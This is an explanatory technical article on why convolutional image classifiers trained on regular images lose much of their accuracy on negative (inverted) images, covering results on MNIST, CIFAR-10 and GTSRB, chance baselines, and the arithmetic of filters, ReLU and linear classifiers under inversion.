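# Testing image classifiers on negative images: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB

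## What is a negative image, and why test a classifier on one?

A negative image is an image with light and dark exchanged, as on developed photographic film. In a colour negative, each colour also turns into its complement. People can usually still tell what a negative shows. An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits. Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn the assignment from labelled examples. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, took networks trained on ordinary images and tested them on negatives. On German traffic signs, the networks' accuracy fell from about 98% to about 12%, while people sorting such signs lost only about one percentage point.

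### Inverting an image

A digital grey image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, brightness inversion replaces every value x with

x* = 1 − x

An image as it stands in its dataset is a regular image, and the result of the inversion is its negative. Consider a patch of four pixels:

```
regular         negative
0.9  0.2        0.1  0.8
0.6  0.5        0.4  0.5
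```

The pale pixel at top left becomes nearly black. The mid-grey pixel at bottom right stays as it was, since 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A pixel of value x changes by |1 − 2x|, so pixels close to black or white cross almost the whole range and mid-greys hardly change. Inverting a second time restores the regular image.

Along the top row, the brightness falls by 0.7 in the regular patch and rises by 0.7 in the negative. The difference between any two pixels a and b changes sign in the same way, because (1 − a) − (1 − b) = −(a − b). A negative image therefore keeps the position and height of every edge but reverses its contrast polarity, which is the term for which side of the edge is lighter.

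A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, and inversion applies to each separately. Pure red, (1, 0, 0), becomes (0, 1, 1), which is cyan. A dull orange, (0.8, 0.5, 0.1), becomes (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), a fairly strong blue. Image files usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the negative of v is 255 − v. *Examining and Mitigating Kernel Saturation in Convolutional Neural Networks using Negative Images* (2021) describes the same operation as a bitwise NOT, which flips each binary digit of the stored value. For example, 200 is 11001000 in binary, and flipping every digit gives 00110111, or 55.

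### How a network classifies an image

A neural network turns pixel values into class scores through a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the output of the layer before, using numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps so that the network correctly labels more and more of the images in a training set. Researchers then measure accuracy on a test set of labelled images that were not used in training. Many also hold back a smaller validation set for choosing settings, such as how long to train.

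In a fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), each unit multiplies each value from the previous layer by a separate weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. An MLP takes an image as one long list of numbers, and its design includes no information about which pixels are neighbours.

A convolutional network (CNN) uses filters in its earlier layers. A filter is a small grid of weights, 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 in the networks that Hosseini and colleagues trained. It slides across the image, and at each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and sums the products. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example with two weights, 1 and −1, which subtracts each pixel from its left-hand neighbour. On a row that is white at both ends and black in the middle, the output is 1 where white changes to black,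 −1 where black changes to white, and 0 everywhere else. This filter detects vertical edges, and the sign of its output gives their polarity. In practice, a CNN learns its filters' weights during training.

The ReLU function (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), usually follows a layer of filters. It keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Without such a step, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Pooling layers then shrink the grid, typically by keeping the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. Some networks also use batch normalization, which subtracts the mean from each internal signal, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. The mean and standard deviation come from batches of images seen during training.

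The last layers are fully connected and produce one score per class. A softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become 67%, 24% and 9%. The probabilities always add up to one, so a softmax classifier cannot output "none of these" and assigns every input, including a negative image, to one of the classes it learned.

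Hosseini and colleagues used LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, for handwritten digits. It has three convolutional layers with 6, 16 and 120 filters, with pooling after each of the first two. These are followed by a fully connected layer of 84 units and a final layer that produces ten scores for the softmax.

A classifier f is invariant to a change T if the change never alters its output, that is, if f(T(x)) = f(x) for every image x. Which invariances are desirable depends on the task. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018), in *AutoAugment*, point out that training on mirrored images helps with small photographs, where a horse can face either way, but not with digits, because a mirrored 2 is no longer a 2. They distinguish building an invariance into the classifier's design, as convolution does for shifts of position, from teaching it through data augmentation, which means adding altered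 copies of the training images with their original labels.

### The three datasets

Hosseini and colleagues ran their tests on three public collections, which other researchers had already used widely for ordinary accuracy measurements.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 10 digits | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 10 kinds of animal and vehicle | 50,000 | 10,000 |
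| GTSRB | colour, various sizes | 43 traffic signs | 39,209 | 12,630 |

MNIST consists of handwritten digits, scaled to a common size and centred. According to *The MNIST Database* by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, half come from employees of the US Census Bureau and half from high-school students, and no writer appears in both the training and test sets.

Descriptions of MNIST conflict on whether its digits are light on dark or dark on light. The files store 0 for the background and 255 for the pen stroke. Software that reads these numbers as brightness shows a light digit on a dark background, so a negative MNIST digit looks like ordinary pen on paper. But LeCun and colleagues call 0 white and 255 black, and *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification* (2021) also describes the original digits as black on white. Which version looks like the "negative"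 therefore depends on the display convention. The test requires only that all the training digits share one polarity and that the inverted test digits have the other.

CIFAR-10 holds small photographs of airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the classes do not overlap. "Truck" covers only big trucks, "automobile" covers cars and SUVs, and pickup trucks belong to neither. The test set has 1,000 images of each class.

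Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues built GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, from about ten hours of daytime video they recorded from a moving car (*Man vs. Computer*). They kept 30 images of each sign, showing it at increasing size and in changing light as the car approached. According to the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which hosts the data, each physical sign appears in only one such set of images. The images of a given sign are either all in the training set or all in the test set. The 39,209 training images therefore show only about 1,300 different signs, so the set is less varied than its size suggests. Hosseini and colleagues resized all the images to 32 × 32 pixels and made a second version in grey so that they could test with and without colour.

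### What guessing would score

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from guessing without looking at the image. If class i makes up a share pᵢ of the test images and the guesser picks it with probability qᵢ, the expected accuracy is the sum of pᵢqᵢ over all classes.

A guesser that picks uniformly among K classes has an expected accuracy of 1/K, whatever each class's share of the images. This is 10% for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1/43, or 2.33%, for GTSRB. But Hosseini and colleagues report that a random classifier scored 3.76% on the GTSRB test images, and they cite the unequal class sizes as an explanation.

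A simple case shows how unequal classes help a guesser. Take two classes, with 90% of the images in one and 10% in the other. Uniform guessing is right half the time. A guesser who names the large class nine times in ten is right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. In general, guessing in proportion to class frequency scores the sum of the squared shares, and this equals

1/K + Σ(pᵢ − 1/K)²

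The second term is zero when all classes are the same size and positive otherwise, so proportional guessing never does worse than uniform guessing.

Some signs are much more common than others in GTSRB, and speed limits account for about a third of the images. A traffic-sign tutorial by PyImageSearch prints the number of test images for each sign, which ranges from 60 for several rare signs to 750 for the 50 km/h limit. Squaring each sign's share of the test images and adding the results gives 3.76%, the expected accuracy of a classifier that guesses signs in proportion to their frequency. Hosseini and colleagues found exactly this figure for their random classifier, so it almost certainly guessed that way. Such a classifier can take the proportions from the training set, because Stallkamp and colleagues kept them the same in the training and test sets.

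A third, higher baseline is a program that always answers "50 km/h", which would be right 5.94% of the time. This baseline is relevant because a network that fails under unfamiliar conditions may assign most inputs to one or two classes instead of spreading its guesses. The accuracy of about 12% on negative traffic signs is above all three baselines.

### What changes and what stays

Test images normally come from the same source as the training images and look much like them, so a network can do well by matching each new image to similar ones from training. Hosseini and colleagues argue that high accuracy on such a test set therefore reveals little about whether the network has learned what defines the class. They think the usual alterations, such as small shifts, rotations or added noise, don't show this either, because they change the image only slightly. A negative has very different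 pixel values from the regular image but keeps the same outlines. On MNIST, most of the picture is background, and each background pixel goes from 0 to 1, the largest change possible.

Inversion thus leaves the edges of an image in place but reverses which side of each edge is lighter (its polarity). In the MNIST training images, the digit's side is always the lighter one, so digits differ only in where their edges lie. A classifier that relied only on the position of edges would have the same accuracy on regular images (its regular accuracy) as on negatives (its negative accuracy). A gap between the two shows that the classifier also relies on something else. The gap alone can't identify what, because inversion changes both the polarity of the edges and the overall brightness of the image, and in colour images it also changes the hues.

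The comparison also assumes that a negative should keep the label of the regular image. Hosseini and colleagues state that inversion keeps the structure and meaning of an image, and *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), from the same group, makes the same point about shape. The assumption is hard to dispute for digits and reasonable for the small photographs in CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are so different that a dog in strange colours is still closer to "dog" than to "ship".

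Traffic signs are a less obvious case because colour is part of their design, and inversion turns a red border cyan and a blue disc yellow. Many signs are very similar, and two speed limits may differ in a single digit. But inversion leaves the digit legible, and no two of the 43 signs differ in colour alone. Stallkamp and colleagues released the images with sets of precomputed features that summarise the directions of edges in small patches. Two otherwise matching sets differ in whether they record each edge's polarity, meaning which side is brighter. The features without polarity would be practically the same for a negative as for a regular image, and a simple linear classifier using them still labelled 93.18% of the test images correctly. With polarity, it reached 95.68%. Most traffic signs are therefore identifiable without polarity, although it carries some useful information.

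The assumption is doubtful when there are many similar classes. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge this about ImageNet, a large collection of photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. These include both the white wolf and the timber wolf, and the negative of a white wolf is a dark animal. The assumption fails when the classes are defined by brightness or colour, as in telling day from night or ripe fruit from unripe.

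Evidence is mixed on the separate question of whether training on negatives is useful. Cubuk and colleagues' automatic search for augmentations tries about 15,000 combinations of 16 image operations on each dataset and favours those that raise accuracy on held-out regular images. Inversion came up often for photographs of house numbers because, they explain, a number's colour matters less than its contrast with the background. The successful combinations for CIFAR-10 almost never included inversion, but a later search method, *Population Based Augmentation* (2019), used it very often on the same images. Neither result directly shows whether inverted images keep their labels, because both searches reward only accuracy on regular images, and an inverted image can still show a frog without helping a network recognise frogs in regular images.

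## How far does accuracy fall on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB?

Networks trained only on regular images kept about a third of their accuracy on negative MNIST digits, about half on negative CIFAR-10 photographs and about an eighth on negative GTSRB traffic signs. Hosseini and colleagues published these results in August 2017. Earlier that year, *Deep Neural Networks Do Not Recognize Negative Images* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2017) had reported lower accuracy on negative MNIST and GTSRB images for a different network, tested on negatives of its own training images.

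### Networks and results

Hosseini and colleagues used LeNet-5 for MNIST. For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, they built small versions of VGG, a family of convolutional networks with 3 × 3 filters. They named these MVGG-5 to MVGG-9, after the number of layers with weights. Each MVGG network ends with two fully connected layers, so MVGG-5 has three convolutional layers and MVGG-9 has seven.

They trained all five on CIFAR-10. For GTSRB they used MVGG-8, training it once on the colour images and once on the grey ones. They held back 10,000 MNIST images, 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a fifth of each GTSRB class for validation. No negatives appeared in the training or validation sets. The last column of the table gives accuracy on negatives divided by accuracy on regular images.

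| Network | Dataset | Regular accuracy | Negative accuracy | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 99.21% | 34.65% | 34.9% |
| MVGG-5 | CIFAR-10 | 78.24% | 38.55% | 49.3% |
| MVGG-6 | CIFAR-10 | 80.86% | 41.66% | 51.5% |
| MVGG-7 | CIFAR-10 | 82.78% | 45.51% | 55.0% |
| MVGG-8 | CIFAR-10 | 83.17% | 46.16% | 55.5% |
| MVGG-9 | CIFAR-10 | 84.01% | 47.88% | 57.0% |
| MVGG-8 | GTSRB, colour | 98.54% | 12.66% | 12.8% |
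| MVGG-8 | GTSRB, grey | 98.12% | 12.29% | 12.5% |

The colour and grey versions of GTSRB show the same signs, and accuracy on their negative images differs by only 0.37 percentage points, or about 47 test images. A grey image has no hues for inversion to change, so swapping light and dark is enough to cause the fall in accuracy.

Accuracy falls by a similar share when a network is trained only on negatives and tested on regular images. In *Examining and Mitigating Kernel Saturation in Convolutional Neural Networks using Negative Images*, Gowdra, Sinha and MacDonell ran this test with ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. It labelled 33.95% of MNIST and 43.73% of CIFAR-10 correctly. The same design trained on regular images reached 99.41% and 80.65%, so the network trained on negatives had 34% and 54% of that accuracy, close to the shares in the table. The researchers ran the test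 once per dataset and thought that training had failed to converge.

A simpler explanation for the drop in accuracy is a mismatch between training and test images. Inversion only reverses the brightness scale, so negatives contain as much information as regular images and should be about as easy to learn. Hosseini and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on negatives. With more training images, these networks improved on negatives but stayed poor on regular images, so negatives are not inherently harder for a network than regular images.

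### Comparison with chance

All the accuracies in the table are above chance, which is 10% for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 3.76% for GTSRB. LeNet-5 also did better than a program that always answers "1", the most common MNIST digit. That program would score 11.35%, based on the digit counts in *Image classification using local tensor singular value decompositions* (2017).

The share of accuracy kept is slightly generous to the networks, since it counts lucky guesses as successes. Subtracting chance from both accuracies corrects for this:

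(negative accuracy − chance) / (regular accuracy − chance)

On this measure, a network that does no better than guessing on negatives scores 0, and one that loses no accuracy scores 1. LeNet-5 scores 0.28 on MNIST, the CIFAR-10 networks score between 0.42 and 0.51, and both GTSRB networks score 0.09. The datasets stay in the same order, but the GTSRB networks now look worse relative to the others.

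Dividing negative accuracy by chance makes MNIST and colour GTSRB look almost equal, at 3.5 and 3.4 times chance. But chance is so low with GTSRB's 43 classes that a network can score more than three times chance and still mislabel seven signs in eight.

### Errors on negative digits

Hosseini and colleagues present LeNet-5's predictions on MNIST in two confusion matrices, one for regular images and one for negatives. Each row is a true digit, each column is a predicted digit, and each cell gives the proportion of that row's images that received that prediction, so correct predictions lie on the diagonal. The diagonal is strong for regular images but much weaker for negatives, which the network too often classifies as 4 or 6.

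This bias inflates the network's accuracy on fours and sixes. A network that labels too many images "4" will get many fours right whether or not it recognises them. But fours and sixes make up only about a fifth of MNIST, so even if LeNet-5 labelled them all correctly, they would account for at most 20 percentage points of its 34.65% accuracy. It must therefore have labelled at least 18% of the other eight digits correctly, despite labelling so many images 4 or 6. This supports the view of Hosseini and colleagues that the network partially recognises negative digits.

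The paper does not explain why the network favours 4 and 6. The bias does not necessarily mean that negative digits look like either one, because a softmax classifier has to pick a class even when none fits well.

### Accuracy during training

Hosseini and colleagues also measured accuracy after each epoch (one pass through the training set) for LeNet-5 on MNIST and for MVGG-8 on CIFAR-10 and both versions of GTSRB. In all four cases, accuracy on the regular test images closely followed validation accuracy, while accuracy on the negatives stayed far below both. They report that the networks tended to get worse on negatives as training continued, and attribute this to overfitting to the distribution of the training data.

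Overfitting usually means that a network learns accidental details of its training images and becomes less accurate on new ones. Validation images normally reveal the problem because the network has not trained on them. Here they could not, because they had the same contrast polarity as the training images. Researchers commonly keep the version of a network with the highest validation accuracy, but this does not detect a decline on negatives and may discard an earlier version that classified them better.

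*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a similar decline in classifiers trained on the original MNIST digits, which became less accurate on digits with changed background colours as training went on. All the original digits have the same black background, so the background cannot help a network tell a 3 from an 8. Training can still produce a network that classifies digits correctly only on that background.

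### Adding shifted and reflected digits

Hosseini and colleagues tested data augmentation by adding shifted and reflected copies of the MNIST digits to the training set and retraining LeNet-5. Its accuracy on regular images hardly changed, from 99.21% to 99.25%, but its accuracy on negative images fell from 34.65% to 12.38%, only about one percentage point better than always answering "1". They repeated the experiment several times with consistent results, and concluded that simple alterations to the training images can make a network more dependent on the kind of images it was trained on.

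The added digits did not help because all of them were still light strokes on a dark background, so they did no more than the original digits to train the network to ignore polarity. The loss of 22 points is harder to explain. One possible cause is longer training, since the extra copies add steps to each epoch and negative accuracy already tended to fall as training continued. Comparing the two networks after the same number of steps would test this. Reflection may also have contributed, because it requires the network to classify a mirrored 2 as a 2. Hosseini and colleagues give one result for shifts and reflections together, so it is unclear which of them lowered accuracy.

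Augmentation has reduced accuracy on unfamiliar images in other experiments too. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, altered MNIST digits in 31 ways, including noise, blur, rotation and inversion. They took a network trained on regular digits, trained it further on all the alterations except one, and tested it on the omitted one. One alteration inverts only a vertical stripe through the middle of the image. The original network labelled 91.47% of these striped digits correctly. After training on the other 30 alterations, which included complete inversion, it labelled only 75.36% correctly. When the extra training included striped digits, accuracy rose to 98.21%.

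Results for the other alterations varied. When the network trained on everything except the alteration being tested, accuracy rose from 56.33% to 87.39% on shifted digits but fell from 96.01% to 85.40% on rescaled digits. Average accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. Training on a wider range of altered images therefore does not reliably improve accuracy on an omitted alteration, and sometimes lowers it.

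### Deeper networks

On CIFAR-10, each additional layer raised accuracy on both regular and negative images. From MVGG-5 to MVGG-9, accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points on regular images and 9.3 on negative images. Hosseini and colleagues infer that deeper networks better capture the important features of the training images.

The larger gain on negatives is less remarkable than it looks, because a percentage point is harder to gain at high accuracy. Going from 80% to 85% means correcting a quarter of the remaining errors, while going from 40% to 45% means correcting only a twelfth. Miller, Taori and colleagues allowed for this by converting accuracies to a probit scale in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard normal curve with that proportion of the area under the curve to its left, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. They evaluated more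 than 3,000 trained models on familiar and unfamiliar test images, and the relationship between the two accuracies was often close to linear on this scale.

On the same probit scale, regular accuracy across the five CIFAR-10 networks rises from 0.78 to 0.99, a gain of 0.21, and negative accuracy rises from −0.29 to −0.05, a gain of 0.24. If negative accuracy had also gained 0.21, MVGG-9 would have scored about 47.0% on negatives instead of 47.88%, so an equal improvement on both kinds of image accounts for about 8.4 points of the 9.3-point gain on negatives. The deeper networks were better classifiers in general, with little sign of a special improvement on negatives.

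The five networks differ in more than depth. MVGG-5 has two pooling layers and MVGG-9 has four, the last of which shrinks the grid to a single position. If the convolutions preserve grid size, as the design of MVGG-9 requires, the first fully connected layer receives 3,072 values in MVGG-5 and 64 in MVGG-9. On that assumption, MVGG-5 has about 404,000 weights in total and MVGG-9 has about 89,000. More pooling or fewer weights could have caused some of the improvement.

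Other choices can matter as much as depth. In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, the same group used a network with MVGG-8's convolutional layers and one more fully connected layer, and held back more training images for validation. The network scored 38.7% on CIFAR-10 negatives with batch normalization and 21.4% without it, compared with 46.16% for MVGG-8.

Miller and colleagues found that longer training usually moved a network along the same line, so that accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images rose together. Hosseini and colleagues, however, saw accuracy on negatives fall during training while regular accuracy held up. Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In one, networks trained to detect tumours in tissue images were tested on images from a hospital that was not in the training set. Networks with 95% accuracy on familiar images ranged from about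 50% to 95% on the new ones. A strong relationship across five networks of different depth therefore does not guarantee that better regular accuracy will bring better accuracy on negatives in other circumstances.

### Does variety within a class explain the differences?

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the better results on CIFAR-10 to the variety within its classes. Its bird photographs, for example, show birds of many colours, so a network that learns to label them all "bird" has to become somewhat tolerant of colour, and this tolerance may carry over to negatives. Images within a GTSRB class are much more alike, which on this account makes the network dependent on particular colours and brightness values. They also argue from the similar results for colour and grey signs that colour images alone do not help, and that a network needs varied examples of each class.

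The explanation is plausible for CIFAR-10 but fits the other two datasets less well. MNIST digits vary in shape, but all have light strokes on the same dark background. Traffic signs appear in changing light and against different surroundings. If variety in colour and brightness were the main influence, accuracy on negative images should be higher for GTSRB than for MNIST, but it is much lower. Hosseini and colleagues also mention the number of classes and the complexity of the features that distinguish them. With only three datasets and several possible influences, many orderings of the datasets would be easy to explain after the fact.

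The datasets differ in other ways that could affect the result:

- **Similarity between classes.** Telling one speed limit from another takes fine detail, while rough information about shape may be enough to tell a ship from a frog.
- **Size of the change.** Photographs contain many mid-tones, which inversion hardly alters, so it may simply be a milder change for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST.
- **Number of separate examples.** Because GTSRB has many images of each physical sign, it offers far fewer separate examples than CIFAR-10.
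- **Polarity.** Photographs can show a dark bird against a bright sky or a white bird against dark water. A network trained on both has already met the two polarities in one class, even if it has learned nothing general about colour.

The choice of network is a less serious problem. Hosseini and colleagues used LeNet-5 for MNIST and MVGG-8 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. When the group used the same design for MNIST and CIFAR-10 in a 2018 follow-up, accuracy was still higher on CIFAR-10 negatives (38.7%) than on MNIST negatives (28.3%).

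In *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, del Río, Florea and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of variety by changing the number of colours in the training data while keeping the rest of the task the same. Their model received a computer-generated image of cubes, spheres and cylinders with a partial description, and had to fill in a missing property, such as an object's shape. They left certain combinations of shape and colour out of the training set and used them for testing. With eight training colours, the model almost always named the wrong shape for these new combinations. Raising the number of colours to 216 improved its accuracy by as much as 89 percentage points.

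The number of images did not explain the improvement. Adding more training images with the original eight colours slightly reduced accuracy on the new combinations, and a model trained on 216 colours with a quarter of the images still did far better than the eight-colour model. Varied colours can therefore cause a model to treat shape separately from colour. But del Río and colleagues used a different kind of network and did not test negatives, so their result supports the explanation for CIFAR-10 but does not confirm it. A more direct test would train networks on equally large sets of photographs that differ in the range of colours within each class, then compare the networks' accuracy on negatives.

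Such a test would also need a definition of variety, which Hosseini and colleagues do not measure. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) note that researchers often leave the term undefined or define it in different ways. The team compared several measures on altered MNIST digits and chest X-rays. Measures that used only the training images had a limited correlation with classification performance. A clinical expert told the team that scanners were the main source of variety in practice, but adding images from another scanner led their models to learn a shortcut, relying on an incidental feature that correlated with the label.

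## Why does inverting the pixels defeat a trained network?

Inversion turns large pixel values into small ones and small values into large ones, while the trained weights stay the same. In the simplest classifiers, this roughly reverses the order of the class scores, so the correct class tends to get the lowest score. In a convolutional network, inversion changes which filters respond at each edge. It also raises the average brightness of a mostly black image and, in many networks, creates a false edge around the border. The arithmetic behind these effects is exact, but experiments have only partly separated how much each one lowers accuracy.

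### Linear classifiers

The simplest softmax classifier has no hidden layers. It gives each class a score s = w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of the pixel values multiplied by that class's weights, and b is a constant known as the bias. In the negative every pixel x becomes 1 − x, so the score becomes

s* = w·(1 − x) + b = Σw + 2b − s

where Σw is the sum of the class's weights. The negative's score is therefore a constant minus the regular score. If the constant is the same for every class, the ranking reverses exactly.

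An example four-pixel image has a bright top row (0.9, 0.7) and a dark bottom row (0.1, 0.2). The three classes have no biases, and their weights are listed in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right.

| Class | Weights | Regular score | Negative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright top row | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 |
| Bright diagonal | +1, −1, −1, +1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Bright left column | +1, −1, +1, −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

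The classifier labels the regular image correctly by a wide margin. On the negative, it ranks the correct class last and gives the highest score to the class it had previously ranked last.

In practice the constants differ between classes, but this helps only a little. Half the constant, Σw/2 + b, is the class's score for a uniform mid-grey image. The scores of an image and its negative average to this grey score, so a class that scores highest on both must also score highest on grey, and only one class can do that. A linear classifier can therefore label both versions of an image correctly only if the image belongs to that class. On the MNIST test set, its accuracies on regular and negative images can add up to at most about 111%, which is 100% plus the share of the most common digit. A linear classifier that labels 90% of regular digits correctly can label at most about 21% of the negatives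 correctly.

*Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that a softmax classifier trained on regular MNIST digits scored 0% on negatives, and MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units scored about 8%, both below the 10% expected from guessing. A classifier that ignored the image would sometimes be right by luck, so a score of 0% means that the classifier still extracts information from the negative digit. Its scores consistently favor wrong answers, as expected when the ranking is reversed.

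The same researchers then trained the softmax classifier on regular and negative digits together. It labelled only about 15% of its own training images correctly, while the MLPs reached high accuracy on both versions. The researchers attribute the 15% to the data not being linearly separable, meaning that no set of weights gives the right class the top score for every image. But inseparability rules out only perfect accuracy, and the limit above would still allow about 56% over the two versions combined.

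The way classifiers are trained probably explains the rest. Training minimises a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the right class. In the example above, the softmax gives the right class a probability of 60% on the regular image and 14% on the negative, for an average loss of 1.23. Ignoring the image and giving each class a probability of one third would produce a lower loss, 1.10.

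The same holds for any linear classifier because cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so the average loss at two sets of scores is never below the loss at their midpoint. For an image and its negative, this midpoint is always the set of scores for plain grey. A linear classifier that minimises the loss over both polarities must therefore give every image the same scores. On MNIST, such a classifier always predicts "1" and is right about 11% of the time, not far from the reported 15%.

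### Bergman's limit for networks without biases

Hidden layers do not always remove the problem. Bergman (2019), in *Symmetry constrained machine learning*, proved a strict limit for one family of multilayer networks. In these networks, the pixel values run from −1 to 1, so inversion changes the sign of each one. The units have no biases, and each applies tanh, an S-shaped function that is odd, meaning that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

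In the proof, changing the sign of every pixel changes the sign of every weighted sum in the first layer. Because tanh is odd, every output of that layer changes sign too. The same happens in each later layer and in the class scores. For each class score s, e^s in the softmax therefore becomes e^(−s), or 1/e^s, so the most probable class for the regular image becomes the least probable for the negative.

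Every image that the network labels correctly therefore has a negative that it labels incorrectly. If R is the regular accuracy and R̄ the negative accuracy, then R̄ can be no larger than the share of regular images that the network gets wrong:

R + R̄ ≤ 1

A network of this kind with 95% regular accuracy cannot exceed 5% on negatives.

Bergman tested the limit on 8 × 8 pixel images of handwritten digits, dark on a light background, after adding copies shifted by one pixel in each direction. The network was fully connected, with hidden layers of 10 and 5 units.

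| Network | Training images | Regular accuracy | Negative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without biases | Regular | 0.84 | 0.001 |
| With biases | Regular | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Without biases | Regular and negative | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| With biases | Regular and negative | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The network without biases had an accuracy of 0.84 on regular digits, which limited it to 0.16 on negatives, but it got almost no negatives right. Adding biases removes the strict limit, yet accuracy on negatives rose only to 0.02. Bergman expects this from a shallow network with small biases, because accuracy changes only gradually as the biases grow. A deep network could amplify small biases into a large departure from the limit.

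The lack of biases did not harm accuracy on regular digits, and Bergman suggests this is because later layers can use a hidden unit as a bias. A unit that adds up all the pixels with a very large weight outputs almost exactly 1 for any image that is mostly background. On a negative, the same unit outputs almost exactly −1, so the substitute bias changes sign along with everything else and the limit still holds.

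When the network without biases was trained on both polarities, the limit would have allowed an accuracy of 0.5 on each, but it reached only about 0.1. The argument about cross-entropy applies here too, if Bergman used that loss. An image and its negative have opposite scores, so the average loss is lowest when the scores are zero, which amounts to guessing.

Ordinary CNNs violate nearly every assumption in the proof. They have biases, and their inputs often run from 0 to 1, in which case inversion turns x into 1 − x rather than −x. ReLU is not odd, since it turns −2 into 0 and leaves 2 as it is. Max pooling is not odd either, because if every value changes sign, it returns minus the smallest original value instead of minus the largest.

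The limit does not hold for such networks in practice. For the LeNet-5 that Hosseini and colleagues trained on MNIST, the two accuracies add up to 133.86%, so the network must have labeled at least 33.86% of the test digits correctly in both versions.

### Filters and ReLU

The derivation for a linear classifier applies equally to a filter in the first layer of a CNN. If z = w·x + b is the filter's response to a patch of the image, its response to the same patch of the negative is

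z* = Σw + 2b − z

If the weights sum to zero and there is no bias, this reduces to z* = −z. ReLU therefore passes a signal where it blocked one in the original image, and blocks a signal where it passed one. The table shows this for the patch (0.2, 0.9), whose negative is (0.8, 0.1).

| Filter | Bias | Σw + 2b | Regular response | Negative response | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, +1) | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.7 becomes 0 |
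| (+1, −1) | 0 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 0 becomes 0.7 |
| (+1, +1) | 0 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 becomes 0.9 |
| (+1, +1) | −1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 becomes 0 |

The first filter detects an edge that gets brighter from left to right, so it outputs nothing on the negative. The second detects the opposite edge and responds instead. The filter (+1, +1) measures brightness instead of edges, and its response to this patch hardly changes. With a bias of −1, however, it responds only where the two pixels sum to more than 1, and its output also reverses.

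Trained networks contain both kinds of filter. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) examines eight typical filters from one family of deep networks. Six closely resemble first derivatives, which subtract the brightness on one side from that on the other, so their weights sum to about zero. The other two have a constant level that the analysis must first subtract.

Inverting an image reverses the polarity of its edges, but a network can still detect them if it has pairs of opposite filters. In *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016) looked for the nearest opposite of each first-layer filter in AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on photographs. Most filters had a much closer opposite than random filters did, though the pattern was weaker in deeper layers. They think the network learns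 both filters in a pair because ReLU discards the negative half of each filter's response. A network trained only on MNIST should also need both, because the two sides of every light stroke have edges of opposite polarity.

The information about edges can therefore survive inversion but arrive in a different place. Consider a row of six pixels that crosses a light stroke two pixels wide:

```
                           regular            negative
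pixels                     0  0  1  1  0  0   1  1  0  0  1  1
(−1, +1), after ReLU       0  1  0  0  0      0  0  0  1  0
(+1, −1), after ReLU       0  0  0  1  0      0  1  0  0  0
```

A second-layer unit can detect the stroke by adding the first filter's output at position 2 to the second filter's output at position 4. This gives 2 for the regular row and 0 for the negative, although both edges are still there. The negative's outputs are in the order that a dark gap between two light areas would produce. MNIST digits contain such gaps, for example inside a 0, so later layers may process a negative's strokes as if they were gaps, though this is an inference and not an experimental result. But *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* plots second-layer outputs for a 9 and its negative, and they differ clearly in a network trained only on regular digits.

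Kuo (2016), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks with A Mathematical Model*, tested the effect of these signs more directly. A LeNet-5 trained on MNIST scored 98.94% on regular test digits and 37.36% on negatives. When Kuo flipped the sign of every weight in the first layer's filters and left the rest of the network unchanged, the two accuracies swapped exactly. The later layers could evidently classify negatives as well as regular digits once the first layer gave them the kind of signals they were trained on.

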